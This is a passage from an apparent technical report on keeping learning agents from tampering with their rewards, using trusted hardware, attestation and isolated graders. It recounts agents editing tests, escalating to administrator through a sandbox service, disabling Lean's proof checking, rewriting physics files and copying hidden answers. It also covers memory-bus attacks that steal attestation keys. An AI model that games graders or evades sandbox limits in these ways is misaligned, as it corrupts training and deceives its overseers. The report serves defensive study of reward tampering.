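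The measurement typically covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the first files it loads and the command that starts it, but not files loaded from disk later. At the workbench, the grader relies on the classifier's weights, the threshold of 0.85 and the serial number of the accepted camera. If these were on an ordinary disk, an attacker could install a classifier that scores every image 0.99 without changing the measurement. To prevent this, the engineers can put the files in the measured initial image, or write their hashes into the measured code and have the grader reject files that don't match.

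### The reward record

The grader signs a record with five fields:

ρ = (run, episode, step, H(x), r)

σ = Sign_sk(H(ρ))

Here x is the signed camera message that the grader scored, and r is the reward. A record might contain run 7, episode 212, step 40, the hash of frame 4,812, and a reward of 1. The training program checks the signature with pk and confirms that it has no earlier record for that step. It then hashes the camera message it stored for step 40 and compares the result with H(x).

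If the record left out the episode and step, an agent that had succeeded once could send the same record after every later failure. If it left out the input hash, an attacker could attach a genuine reward to a different observation. Liao and colleagues found a similar weakness in proofs that covered a reward computation but not its context.

Training gives credit to actions, so the record should cover them too. Otherwise an attacker who edited the log of the arm's movements could make training strengthen a movement that had nothing to do with the success. The arm's controller could sign the commands it carries out, and the grader could include them in x.

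An agent might also delete the records of its failures. The training program should count a missing reward as 0 instead of discarding the episode, because discarding it would leave only the successes in the data.

### Why the training update belongs inside the boundary

Suppose the reward arrives intact. A simple form of the training update is

Δθ = α · r · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

The agent's parameters are θ, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability it gives to action a in state s. The gradient ∇_θ points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the change. If holding up a photograph earns r = 0, the parameters don't change. A process with access to the training computer's memory could set r to 1. Protecting r alone achieves little, because the same process could also substitute another action, replace the gradient, write new parameters directly, or switch off the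 signature check.

The parameters, the stored experience, the update and the code that checks the records all need to be inside a TEE. The verifier can attest the training program the same way it attests the grader, then send it the grader's public key over an encrypted connection.

A TEE on an ordinary processor is too slow to train a large network. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on training that protects the privacy of the people in a dataset, proposes sending the heavy gradient calculations to a fast but unprotected graphics processor (GPU). The TEE holds the model and the state of the optimiser (the program that updates the model), and repeats a random sample of the GPU's calculations to check the results.

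If the TEE recomputes a fraction c of the batches and an attacker falsifies k of them, the chance that the attacker goes undetected is (1 − c)^k. With c = 1 per cent, that chance is 99 per cent for one false batch, about 37 per cent for 100, and less than 1 per cent for 500. The method should therefore catch an attacker who needs many updates to change the agent's behaviour. It is a poor defence against one who needs only a single update, so engineers would also have to limit the size of each update.

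### Tying the GPU to the processor

Newer GPUs have TEEs of their own, which removes the need to sample. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's version, describes how such a GPU proves its identity. Each GPU has an identity key in its fuses. The GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs attestation reports. Five certificates connect that key to NVIDIA's root key. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the GPU's report includes a challenge and identifies its driver and firmware. The verifier then obtains NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements.

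Two genuine reports don't show that the two chips are working together. An attacker could present a processor's report from one machine and a GPU's report from another, while an ordinary GPU did the training. *C8s* (2026) explains that a GPU in confidential mode must have a processor with a TEE as its partner, and that trust in the pair starts from the processor. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, connect the two by putting three items in the processor's report:

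report data = (N, H(GPU report), H(pk))

The isolated program on the processor obtains the GPU's report, checks it and sets up an encrypted session with that GPU. The hash then commits the program to that report. The session is as important as the hash because it ensures that later data go to the GPU that passed the check. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) states that the GPU releases its session keys only after the verifier validates the attestation chain.

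The Blackwell benchmark also describes encrypted links between the GPUs in one system. These links remove a limitation reported in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), that confidential computing did not support several GPUs at once. Attesting training across many machines is still a problem. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) leaves it to future work, because a corrupted machine could affect the shared result and verification would become more complex.

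Some of the agent's activity should stay outside the training program's TEE. A robot's network only outputs motor commands, but a coding agent writes and runs programs. If those programs ran in the same TEE as the training update, the agent would be inside the boundary meant to keep it out. *Proof-of-Guardrail* has a similar weakness. The developer's agent runs in the same TEE as the safety filter, but the measurement doesn't cover the agent, so a flaw in the measured program might let the agent bypass the filter. The paper suggests loading agents only as text prompts that cannot execute.

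### What a valid attestation establishes

A valid AMD report shows that genuine hardware, with a particular firmware version, started a virtual machine from a particular set of bytes, and that the machine supplied certain data, here the hash of the challenge and the key. The report may not identify the individual chip. Some cloud companies don't want to reveal the chip's identity, so AMD offers them a signing key whose certificate omits it. The engineers would then know what class of hardware runs the grader, but not whether it is the machine in their locked room or one that a stranger can open.

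The attestation report describes only how the machine started and doesn't show that the code is correct. If a malformed image triggers a bug in the grader that lets an attacker run instructions inside the TEE, the attacker can sign any reward with sk. Another attestation won't reveal the attack, because the new report contains the same launch measurement. Bodea and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own design, where they assume that a component keeps behaving as measured after it passes its check.

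Repeated attestation is therefore useful mainly when the grader restarts first. Restarting from the measured image, with a new key, removes an intruder who was present only in memory. In tests by Bodea and colleagues, a protected virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, and attesting the platform took another 8.3 seconds, so restarting every hour would take less than 1 per cent of the grader's time. The intruder could return through the same bug, but would have to break in again every hour.

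Asad and colleagues warn that an attacker who exploits the program before it requests its report might make it commit to a key the attacker chose. The grader should therefore refuse all camera data until the verifier has accepted its key.

Attestation doesn't establish that a program measures what its owners intended. In the *Proof-of-Guardrail* experiments, one filter, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe content in a test dataset. A user could therefore have proof that the filter ran and still receive an unsafe answer. For this reason, *Proof-of-Guardrail* warns against advertising its method as proof of safety.

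They also point out that the filter's code must be public for users to know which measurement to expect, which lets a dishonest developer study the code and craft inputs that defeat the filter. By contrast, a training team both writes the grader and runs the verifier, so it can keep the code secret from the agent and still check the measurement.

### Attested AI systems and their costs

As of October 2026, no published research seems to describe a system that trains an agent on hardware-attested rewards, although AI companies may have built one privately. Several published systems attest related parts of the process.

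Schnabl and colleagues' system for attesting benchmark results comes closest to the workbench grader. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE, so neither has to reveal its files to the other. The TEE runs the audit code on the model in a sandbox and produces an attestation that ties the hashes of the model, code and test data to the result. A public log stores the attestation, and users can later check that the model answering them is the one that received the score.

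Bodea and colleagues built Omega, a system for running cloud agents that handle private data. They designed it on the assumption that the agents themselves may misbehave, which makes it unusually relevant to reward tampering. Each agent runs in a sandbox, and a component outside its control determines which tools the agent may call and logs what the agent does.

Chantasantitam and colleagues attest the training itself with a report that ties the hashes of the training data, settings and initial design to the hash of the finished model. Training draws records in random order, so they use a hash that doesn't depend on order, as Gan and Ghodsi do in *Sentry*. They also hash each record together with its index, so that an attacker can't replace the record the program requested with a different one.

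*Proof-of-Guardrail* is meant to show users that an agent's developer ran the advertised safety filter. The table compares the systems' threat models and measured overhead.

| System | Attackers considered | Outside the threat model or taken on trust | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Anyone controlling the network or the host, including people with physical access | Denial of service; trust in the hardware vendor, Amazon | 2.2 times the price per token of an unprotected processor |
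| Bodea and colleagues | The cloud operator, other agents, outside tools | Physical, side-channel and denial-of-service attacks | Each agent turn 7% slower than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than in containers |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Anyone controlling the host's software, storage or network | Physical, side-channel and denial-of-service attacks | 0.01–5.6% more time for training; up to 2.3% for fine-tuning |
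| *Proof-of-Guardrail* | A developer who skips or alters the filter | Errors in the filter; trust in Amazon | 25–38% more delay; 18.5 times the hourly price |

In Schnabl and colleagues' detailed prices, running the model in the TEE cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. They give a ratio of 21.7 for the system in their introduction, but in the detailed prices that ratio is for an unprotected CPU. Most of the extra cost comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU, and the researchers expect a version with confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use.

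Omega's 7 per cent figure excludes the time spent measuring components. Measuring and attesting took 15.6 seconds for a model and 1.6 seconds for an agent, though the system can reuse the results. The prototype also ran without two of the design's protections: the hardware privilege levels that separate agents from the software supervising them, and the checks on software as it starts. The researchers estimate that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03 per cent.

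Chantasantitam and colleagues measured training overheads against a machine that already uses a TEE, so the figures include only the overhead of hashing and attesting. In their tests, answering a single prompt took 43.3 seconds with attestation and 14.5 without, mainly because the system spent about 27 seconds hashing the model and its other data. In a session of 50 prompts, the overhead fell to about 11 per cent. To save time, a grader should likewise hash its classifier once at the start, not for every frame.

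The protected machine in *Proof-of-Guardrail* cost $0.192 an hour, compared with about one cent for the ordinary one, because the TEE had to hold a whole operating system in memory. Both prices are negligible next to those of a robot arm and a training GPU.

These results suggest that attesting the workbench grader would add an acceptable overhead, but none of them measures the overhead of the complete design. The best evidence about GPUs is Omega's test of a language model generating text on one GPU, in which confidential mode reduced throughput by less than 3 per cent. Training moves data in different patterns and could slow down more.

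### What a complete system would still need

An attested grader still needs to be connected to an attested training update. Chantasantitam and colleagues attested training runs on datasets that existed beforehand. In reinforcement learning, the agent produces new data as it changes, so each update would need an attestation that included the hash of the old parameters, the reward records used, and the hash of the new parameters. Linking these attestations in order would also provide the log that engineers need to restore an agent after discovering false rewards.

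Current systems tend to protect rewards with software. *LEGO-RL* runs each attempt by a coding agent in a separate sandbox. It reports shortcuts by agents, as well as faults in the environments that made the reward independent of the agent's actions. Attestation wouldn't have helped with those faults, since the hardware would have reported the faulty environment accurately.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies TEEs and attestation to software that helps assess funding applications. As with a reward, the score must be tied to a particular program, but no agent learns from the score.

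In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) similarly conclude that several hardware components seem ready for limited uses, but no widely established framework combines them. They caution that protecting one component of an agent doesn't automatically protect its memory, its tools or the connections between processors.

### Repeating the computation on several machines

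Engineers could avoid relying on one chip maker by running the grader on several machines from different makers and accepting the majority's answer. With three machines, the majority is still correct if one gives false results. This takes roughly three times the computation of a single grader, plus the time spent waiting for a second answer. The added computation is small if the grader is a small image classifier. Doing the whole training run three times would add far more, so the method suits the grader better than the training update.

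Three computers running the same program share its bugs, and one stolen administrator's password may open all of them. Their arithmetic must also be nearly identical, because rounding differences could give the same frame a score of 0.8500001 on one processor and 0.8499999 on another. With a threshold of 0.85, only the first would earn a reward. The engineers could make every machine calculate in the same order or treat scores close to the threshold as failures.

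The same computation can also be repeated on several TEEs. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running their audits separately on different makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. They acknowledge that this makes secrets less safe, because breaking one TEE is enough to leak them. For rewards, integrity matters more than secrecy. If the training program required matching rewards from an AMD machine and an Intel machine, an attacker would have to break both designs to forge a reward, though a fault in either machine would stop training.

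### Mathematical proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on trusted hardware, but they are far slower. Liao and colleagues' proofs took up to about 3.5 minutes per reward. Proving the training update is harder still. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite earlier work that took about 15 minutes to cryptographically verify one training iteration of VGG11, an image-recognition network that is small by current standards. At that rate, proving 10,000 iterations one after another would take about 104 days.

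Related methods compute on encrypted data or divide a calculation among parties who hide their inputs from each other. Forough and colleagues put the slowdown from these methods at a factor of 100 to 10,000, so a classifier that normally takes 10 milliseconds would need between 1 and 100 seconds. The methods are designed mainly to keep data secret, which the workbench doesn't require.

Liao and colleagues suggest using proofs only when somebody disputes a result. The training program would accept each reward immediately, and the grader would have to prove it only if someone challenged it. This works for a customer who suspects a company of overcharging. It is less suitable for training, because an agent that benefits from a false reward has no reason to challenge it.

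Random audits would solve that problem. An auditor whom the agent can't influence could demand a proof for one reward in a thousand, chosen after the grader has signed them all. The grader would have to keep the original inputs until the audit ended. The engineers would also need saved copies of the agent to undo the effect of any false reward the auditor found.

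## What an isolated grader still lets through

The best evidence about how much isolation helps comes from language-model agents that write and repair software. The agent works on files in a sandbox, an isolated workspace, and submits the result. A grader then runs tests on the result and returns a reward. Developers already separate agents from graders with ordinary software, and researchers have examined many recorded attempts to bypass this separation.

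### How developers keep agents away from graders

*LEGO-RL* reports how often coding agents took shortcuts before its developers added defences. Agents edited test files at rates of 2.4 to 19.4 per cent. They read the project's version history, which can contain the official fix, at rates of 4.6 to 20.5 per cent, and they downloaded that fix in 1.9 per cent of cases. The training system now hides the history while the agent works, restricts network access, holds back the tests until grading, and undoes edits to test files.

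*Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two grading procedures for another coding agent. For general command-line tasks, the system waits until the agent has exited, then copies a hidden checking program into the agent's sandbox, runs it and deletes it. For repairs to existing software, the system extracts only the agent's changes, applies them to a clean copy of the project in a new sandbox, and runs the tests there.

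Running the checker in a new sandbox gives much better protection than running it where the agent worked. A checker that runs where the agent worked depends on programs the agent may have replaced. The agent could also leave a program running that overwrites the checker when it arrives.

An agent's reward reveals something about the grader that produces it. Over thousands of attempts, training strengthens whatever behavior passes the hidden tests, even if the agent never reads them. So Li and colleagues seem to go too far when they argue that an agent can't train against a grader it can't observe.

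*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) combines several safeguards in a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks. The grader runs on a copy of the agent's work in a separate container, a sandbox with its own files. It rebuilds the program from source and runs it under an unprivileged user account that can't read the expected outputs or write the reward. It also stops the agent's processes before computing the score.

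The developers themselves attacked early versions of these graders. In one attack, a background process overwrote the reward file with a 1. In another, a submitted program opened the file of expected outputs and passed 62 of 133 test cases. The score now travels through a channel that the agent can't write to, and only the administrator account can read the expected outputs.

### What a TEE would share with these measures

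Containers on one machine usually share an operating system, so an agent that takes control of that system can reach the grader. A grader in an attested TEE should withstand such an attack. The table compares the software measures with what a TEE would do.

| Software measure | What it prevents | What a TEE would do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate grading environment | Interference from the agent's processes and altered tools | Provide the same separation, even if the agent controls the host's operating system |
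| Unprivileged user for submitted code | Submitted code reading answers or writing the score | Nothing, if the grader and the submitted code share one TEE |
| Tests added after the agent finishes | The agent reading or editing the tests | Keep the tests encrypted in memory, though developers still decide when to release them |
| Hidden version history and restricted network | Copying a known answer | Nothing |

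A grader for programming tasks often has to run the agent's code. To keep that code from interfering with a grader in a TEE, engineers would still need to run the code in an unprivileged process inside the TEE, run it in a second TEE, or use hardware privilege levels like those in the Omega design.

*BenchShield* describes an incident showing both the use and the limits of stronger isolation. An agent working as an ordinary user couldn't write to the folder that the grader would inspect. It searched the sandbox and found that its management service accepted commands without a password. The agent then used this service to gain administrator rights and put its answer in the folder. The grader rejected the file, so the reward was 0.

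A TEE around the grader wouldn't have stopped the agent, because the agent changed only the files the grader was going to read. If the same service had also managed the grader's container, the agent might have been able to alter the grader itself, and a TEE could have stopped that.

### BenchShield's study of recorded attacks

*BenchShield* is a system that monitors how agents' work turns into scores. Its developers drew on more than 31,000 public runs from three benchmarks and selected 456 for close study. Three people reviewed each run independently, then settled their disagreements. They judged that 314 of the 456, or 69 per cent, contained reward hacking, meaning that the agent pursued reward by some route other than the intended task. The count includes failed attempts. Reward hacking is a broader category than reward tampering because it also covers exploiting a badly chosen test.

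The 69 per cent figure does not estimate how often agents do this in normal use, because the collection deliberately includes attacks that people asked agents to attempt as well as unprompted ones. The collection is also unrepresentative because two of the benchmarks, SkillsBench and ClawsBench, account for 31,482 runs but supplied only 73 of the 456. The other 383 came from public checks by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3, a set of command-line tasks. The study is much better evidence about how attacks work than about how common they are.

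Agents usually did some legitimate work before attacking. They began looking for information early, but the median first attempt came 60 per cent of the way through a run and the median first success at 76 per cent. Inspecting the sandbox before the agent starts would therefore miss most attacks in progress, though it could find the weaknesses that make them possible.

The researchers classified those weaknesses by seven "integrity dimensions", which are conditions that a trustworthy score must meet. They then worked out which recorded attacks each of six common isolation measures would have made impossible on its own.

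| Condition | Example of a breach | Measures that removed breaches |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot see protected information | It finds the expected answers | Separate environment, hidden grader files, unprivileged agent |
| The agent cannot control what belongs to the grader | It replaces a program the grader uses | Separate environment, unprivileged agent, read-only task files |
| Only the declared work reaches the grader | An extra file slips in with the submission | Separate environment |
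| The score comes from the grader | The system reads a score the agent wrote | Separate environment |
| A failed check counts as a failure | A crashed test counts as a pass | None |
| Logs, feedback and leftover files give nothing away | A log reveals hidden test results | Separate environment |
| The test captures the intended task | A copied answer passes as original work | None |

A separate grading environment was by far the most effective measure. For each of the first four conditions in the table, it removed the recorded attacks in 82 to 95 per cent of the affected task packages (the files and settings that define each task).

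Hiding the grader's files until grading gave most of the same benefit against leaked information. Running the agent as an unprivileged user removed roughly half of the breaches of the first two conditions. Making task files read-only removed a third of the cases where agents controlled something belonging to the grader. Blocking the network removed only 2 per cent, because most attacks in the collection were local. Restricting system calls also removed 2 per cent.

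These percentages come from tracing recorded attacks, not from running the agents again with each measure in place. An agent that found one route closed might look for another. The figures show how many known routes each measure closes, and they probably overstate how much it would reduce successful attacks.

No measure helped when the grader treated a failed check as a pass, because the fault lies in how the grader interprets a result, not in who can reach it. The mistake often helped an attack that had begun elsewhere. In 21 cases, an agent first gained control of something belonging to the grader and then benefited when the grader accepted a failure. The remedy is to count a failed check as a failure. *Multi-step SWE* does this by giving a reward of 0 if the build fails, grading takes too long, or a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should.

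Isolation was equally ineffective when the test didn't accurately measure whether the agent had done the task. This problem is harder to fix because someone has to notice the difference between what the grader accepts and what people want.

### Correct computations with false results

In the theorem-proving case mentioned earlier, the agent was working in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It submitted an invalid proof along with a setting that turned off part of Lean's checking. The isolated grader worked as intended, applying the submission to a clean project and rebuilding everything from scratch. But because the setting was part of the submission, it also took effect in the rebuilt project, so a successful build no longer showed that the proof was valid. The grader correctly reported that the build had succeeded, and the agent received the full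 reward.

In another *BenchShield* case, the agent had to write a program that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. The grader would run the program and simulate the movements. During grading, the program could rewrite the robot's description so that its parts weighed almost nothing and its joints had no damping. Almost any movement would then satisfy the physical checks. In a complete log, the grader would have appeared as the process that changed the description, because it was running the agent's code at the time.

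This kind of failure can occur even when the agent doesn't submit code. In a third task, the agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It found a public copy of the hidden answers, downloaded them and converted them into the required format. The submission passed ten tests and earned a reward of 1.00, the same as an honest run that inferred the answers from the records. The grader could not distinguish the two runs by their final files, since both were acceptable.

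Attestation would not have exposed any of these attacks. In the Lean case, the signed statement would have correctly recorded that the grader gave this submission a score of 1. The reward would still have been false because the submission had changed what the grader's check meant.

An isolated grader can run exactly as written and still give the wrong reward if the agent can shape its inputs. Engineers can't exclude all such inputs, because a grader has to examine the agent's work. They need a test that distinguishes real success from the alternatives the agent can produce, and isolating the grader doesn't ensure that its test can do this.

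The workbench camera has an advantage over a programming task because the classifier treats each frame as data and doesn't execute it unless a software bug allows that. A robot arm therefore has no obvious equivalent of the Lean setting, though it can still arrange the scene to mislead the classifier.

Graders of software can keep this advantage only if they handle file formats carefully. *BenchShield* notes a recurring weakness in which the grader opens a submitted file using a method that can run instructions stored inside it. The developers may think they are accepting data when they are accepting a program. If the grader runs in a TEE, those instructions run in the TEE too.

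### Attacking graders in order to repair them

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested separation directly by asking agents to attack graders, which they call verifiers. In a preliminary audit of 1,860 command-line tasks, three models that had not seen the graders' code found ways to pass 409 tasks (22 per cent) without doing the work.

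Blocking one attack often left others open. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty software packages with the right names, starting a dummy process that looked like the display program, or replacing the command that lists resolutions with a script that printed the expected answer.

The main experiment first moved each grader into its own sandbox and copied over only the agent's expected output. A second AI agent with full access to the grader's code then looked for attacks on it, and a third repaired any weakness the attacker found. Before accepting a repair, the system reviewed the change, replayed known honest solutions, and had a fresh agent solve the task without seeing the grader. This cycle could run up to 15 times.

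The attacking and repairing agents used relatively weak models, GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, and the researchers tested the results against stronger ones. The table gives Claude Opus 5's average success rate over three attempts per task when the researchers told it to get the reward without doing the task.

| Benchmark | Could Opus 5 read the grader's code? | Original grader | After separation | After separation and repair |
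|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench, 102 tasks | No | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Terminal Bench, 102 tasks | Yes | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| KernelBench, 53 tasks | No | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| KernelBench, 53 tasks | Yes | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| SETA, 155 tasks | No | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| SETA, 155 tasks | Yes | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |

Separating the grader from the agent worked well against attackers that had to guess how the grader operated, especially on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors. It did little against attackers that could read the grader's code. With access to the code, GPT-5.6-Sol, another of the stronger models, even saw its success rate on Terminal Bench rise from 82.4 to 89.9 per cent after separation. Repairs reduced that rate to 49.3 per cent.

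Part of the benefit of isolating the grader therefore depends on keeping its code secret. A training team can keep the code private, but an agent in training gets feedback on every attempt, so it may gradually learn some of what the code would reveal. For a long training run, the attack rates with visible code seem the more cautious estimate, although this experiment didn't test agents in training.

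A KernelBench task shows why repairs take several rounds. The agent had to write a fast program that calculates averages, and the grader checked both its answers and its speed. Isolation and a change in the order of steps stopped early attacks that overwrote or copied the reference answers. The attacking agent then returned correct answers during the accuracy check and zeros during the speed test. When the grader began checking every timed answer, the attacker calculated the average once and returned the stored result each time, which worked because the input never changed. The grader now uses a new input for every run.

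*Multi-step SWE* reports the same weakness in a cryptography task. A program that stored earlier outputs appeared to be 194 times faster than the original, whereas the benchmark's reference solution was 38 times faster. In both benchmarks, the measurements were accurate, but the program no longer did the work the speed test was meant to time.

The attack rates show what a model can do when asked to cheat, which may differ from what it would do on its own. They also depend on GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the models under test, which decided whether each rewarded attempt was really an attack. A grader can still be insecure when the average attack rate falls. After all the repairs, Opus 5 could still defeat 71.6 per cent of the Terminal Bench tasks at least once in three attempts when it could read the grader's code.

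Repairs can also make honest work fail. When Zeng and colleagues removed the checks on proposed repairs, Opus 5's success rate at honest work fell from 91.2 to 71.2 per cent, while its success rate at attacks fell only from 63.1 to 57.5 per cent.

### When honest work pays better

Under the earlier rule, tampering is the better strategy when its chance of success, p, exceeds the expected reward for honest work, r. These results give rough estimates of both. On Terminal Bench with the original graders, Opus 5 solved 93.1 per cent of attempts honestly, while attacks with access to the code succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time. After separation, the figures were 94.4 and 96.1 per cent, so tampering was still slightly better. After repairs, they were 91.2 and 63.1 per cent, which made honest work considerably better.

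The repaired graders may be less safe on harder tasks than this comparison suggests. The researchers chose tasks that the weaker model could solve, so r was high. Agents do much worse on *Multi-step SWE*, where every task is a series of steps that each take hours and earn a separate reward. The strongest model in that study, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8 per cent of the steps. If attacks there succeeded as often as Opus 5's did against the repaired Terminal Bench graders, tampering would again have the higher expected reward.

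The rule also treats every task alike, but an agent could choose when to tamper. It might work honestly on easy tasks and tamper only where honest work usually fails. Keeping the average attack rate below the average honest success rate therefore doesn't remove the incentive to tamper.

### Records of how the agent earned its score

Isolation does not block every attack, so developers also need to recognise attacks afterwards. *BenchShield* records which files the agent accessed, what it submitted, what the grader received, and where the score came from. AI auditors then examine questions that need judgement, such as whether a downloaded file contained the answers.

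In a test on 144 runs, this method gave a verdict on 126, and 121 of those verdicts were correct. None of the 60 deliberate attacks passed as a clean run, though the method missed the agent's use of a weakness in two and reached no verdict on eight. It also wrongly flagged the agent in three honest runs. The structural checks take under two minutes and need no language model, but the full audit costs between $5 and $10 per run, too much to use it on every attempt in a large training programme.

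A language model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the final outcome classified 36 per cent of a sample correctly. The researchers conclude that transcripts don't contain enough information to detect reward hacking reliably. A result so far below chance also suggests that the model and the human reviewers applied different definitions of reward hacking.

Records from the surrounding system are useful only if the agent can't alter them. *BenchShield* assumes that the host computer and its operating system report accurately. A TEE could reduce that dependence by numbering and signing each record as it arrives. If an agent later took over the host, it couldn't change the earlier records without being detected.

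## Attacks on the hardware itself

A TEE protects the grader only while its keys stay secret. The most valuable key is the processor's attestation key. Anyone who copies it can sign a false report that the approved grader is running, then send the training program any rewards they choose. The false report passes verification because its signature is valid and the attacker can easily copy the expected code measurement from an earlier report.

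Research published since 2025 shows that stealing such keys costs far less than many users had assumed. Most of the attacks need a small device inside the server, but one needs only software.

### Devices on the memory bus

A processor keeps little data on its own chip. A TEE encrypts the rest and sends it to memory modules, which plug into slots on the motherboard. An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a module and its slot, where it can record the traffic or interfere with it.

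Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer to make two memory addresses lead to the same physical cells, so an attacker who can't use the protected address can use the other one. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) had achieved a similar effect for about $10 with brief access to a memory module. Intel and AMD responded by adding a check for duplicate addresses when the machine starts. Battering RAM evades this check because its interposer creates the duplicates after startup.

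WireTap and TEE.fail, both from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only record the traffic. WireTap works on DDR4, an older type of memory, and TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory in newer servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

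The table compares the three attacks. SGX and TDX are Intel's TEE technologies, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines. SEV-SNP is AMD's TEE technology. The cost of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, and the Intel generations come from Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025).

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Processors affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
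| Battering RAM | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon (SGX); AMD SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 | Access to protected memory, including Intel attestation keys |
| WireTap | A memory slot | Under $1,000 | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon (SGX) | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | A memory slot and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 (SGX, TDX); AMD Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) | An Intel attestation key; on AMD, a signing key from a program inside the TEE |

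No update removes the underlying weakness in any of the three. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers confirmed this for their attack. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change the memory encryption through an update.

TEE.fail requires an attacker who is a malicious administrator and also has physical access, which combines two of ANSSI's four types of attacker. The researchers' equipment could watch only one of at least 16 memory channels, so they modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also controlled when the protected program ran.

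Published times are less reliable than published costs. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, citing the study, reports that WireTap extracted a key within 45 minutes. For TEE.fail, Schneier (2025) gives three minutes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15. These two figures may cover different parts of the attack. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation to recover the key, so preparation probably takes most of the time.

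All three attacks exploit deterministic encryption. The processor computes the encrypted result C = E_K(a, m), where m is the data, a is its address in memory and K is the encryption key. The same data at the same address always produces the same C. Suppose the grader writes each reward, 0 or 1, to one fixed address. An observer on the memory bus sees only two different values of C, and can work out which is which after watching a few attempts with known outcomes. A signing program has a similar weakness if it repeatedly looks up entries in a small table in an order determined by its secret key. By recognising the encrypted entries, an observer can recover the signing key a few bits at a time without breaking the encryption.

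### What a stolen key can forge

Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that underlies both SGX and TDX attestation from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully trusted and up to date. With that key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, one of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at Intel's highest trust level. A verifier that compared the measurements with reference values would have rejected that report, but the forgers could have inserted the correct values just as easily.

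An attacker could therefore buy a server, extract its key at home, and use the key to impersonate the workbench grader over the network without ever touching it. Keeping the real grader in a locked room doesn't prevent this if the verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. A training team that owns its grader can do this easily by recording the processor's identity before training starts.

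A stolen processor key also undermines GPU attestation. In the design by Bodea and colleagues, the processor's report contains a hash of the GPU's report, which ties the two chips together. Someone who can forge the processor's report can include the hash of any GPU's report. The TEE.fail researchers told SecurityWeek that NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on confidential virtual machines as its trust anchor. They took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. They ran a notebook program and a front end for a language model without any TEE protection, and both passed attestation.

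The attack did not require breaking NVIDIA's own keys. At the workbench, an attacker could use it to run the training update on an unprotected GPU while the verifier still received valid evidence of a protected one.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted a signing key from a program in a confidential virtual machine, not the processor's attestation key. The workbench grader signs rewards with the same kind of signing key, sk. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but the feature doesn't hide memory traffic from a device on the bus.

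These attacks mainly break confidentiality by revealing secrets. A reward channel needs integrity more than confidentiality, so the harm depends on which secret the attacker reads.

| What the attacker reads | What it makes possible | How engineers can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Camera frames | Little, since the agent can already see the bench | No change needed for the reward |
| The classifier or hidden tests | Preparing work that fools the grader | Replace the classifier or tests |
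| The grader's key sk | Forging this grader's rewards | Remove the intruder and restart with a new key |
| The processor's attestation key | Impersonating an approved grader | Refuse reports from that processor |

The last two matter most because they turn a failure of confidentiality into a failure of integrity. A stolen attestation key also gives the attacker control over every later reward until somebody notices. In the earlier illustration, this kind of lasting control made even unlikely attacks worthwhile.

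TEE.fail also weakens the case for requiring matching rewards from an Intel machine and an AMD machine. An attacker must still compromise both computers, but the same method works on both makers' memory encryption, so using two brands provides less independence than it appears to.

### Why the manufacturers call these attacks out of scope

Neither company disputes the results. Intel describes WireTap and Battering RAM as "outside the scope of the boundary of protection" of its memory encryption, and doesn't plan to assign a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP" and that the company plans no mitigations.

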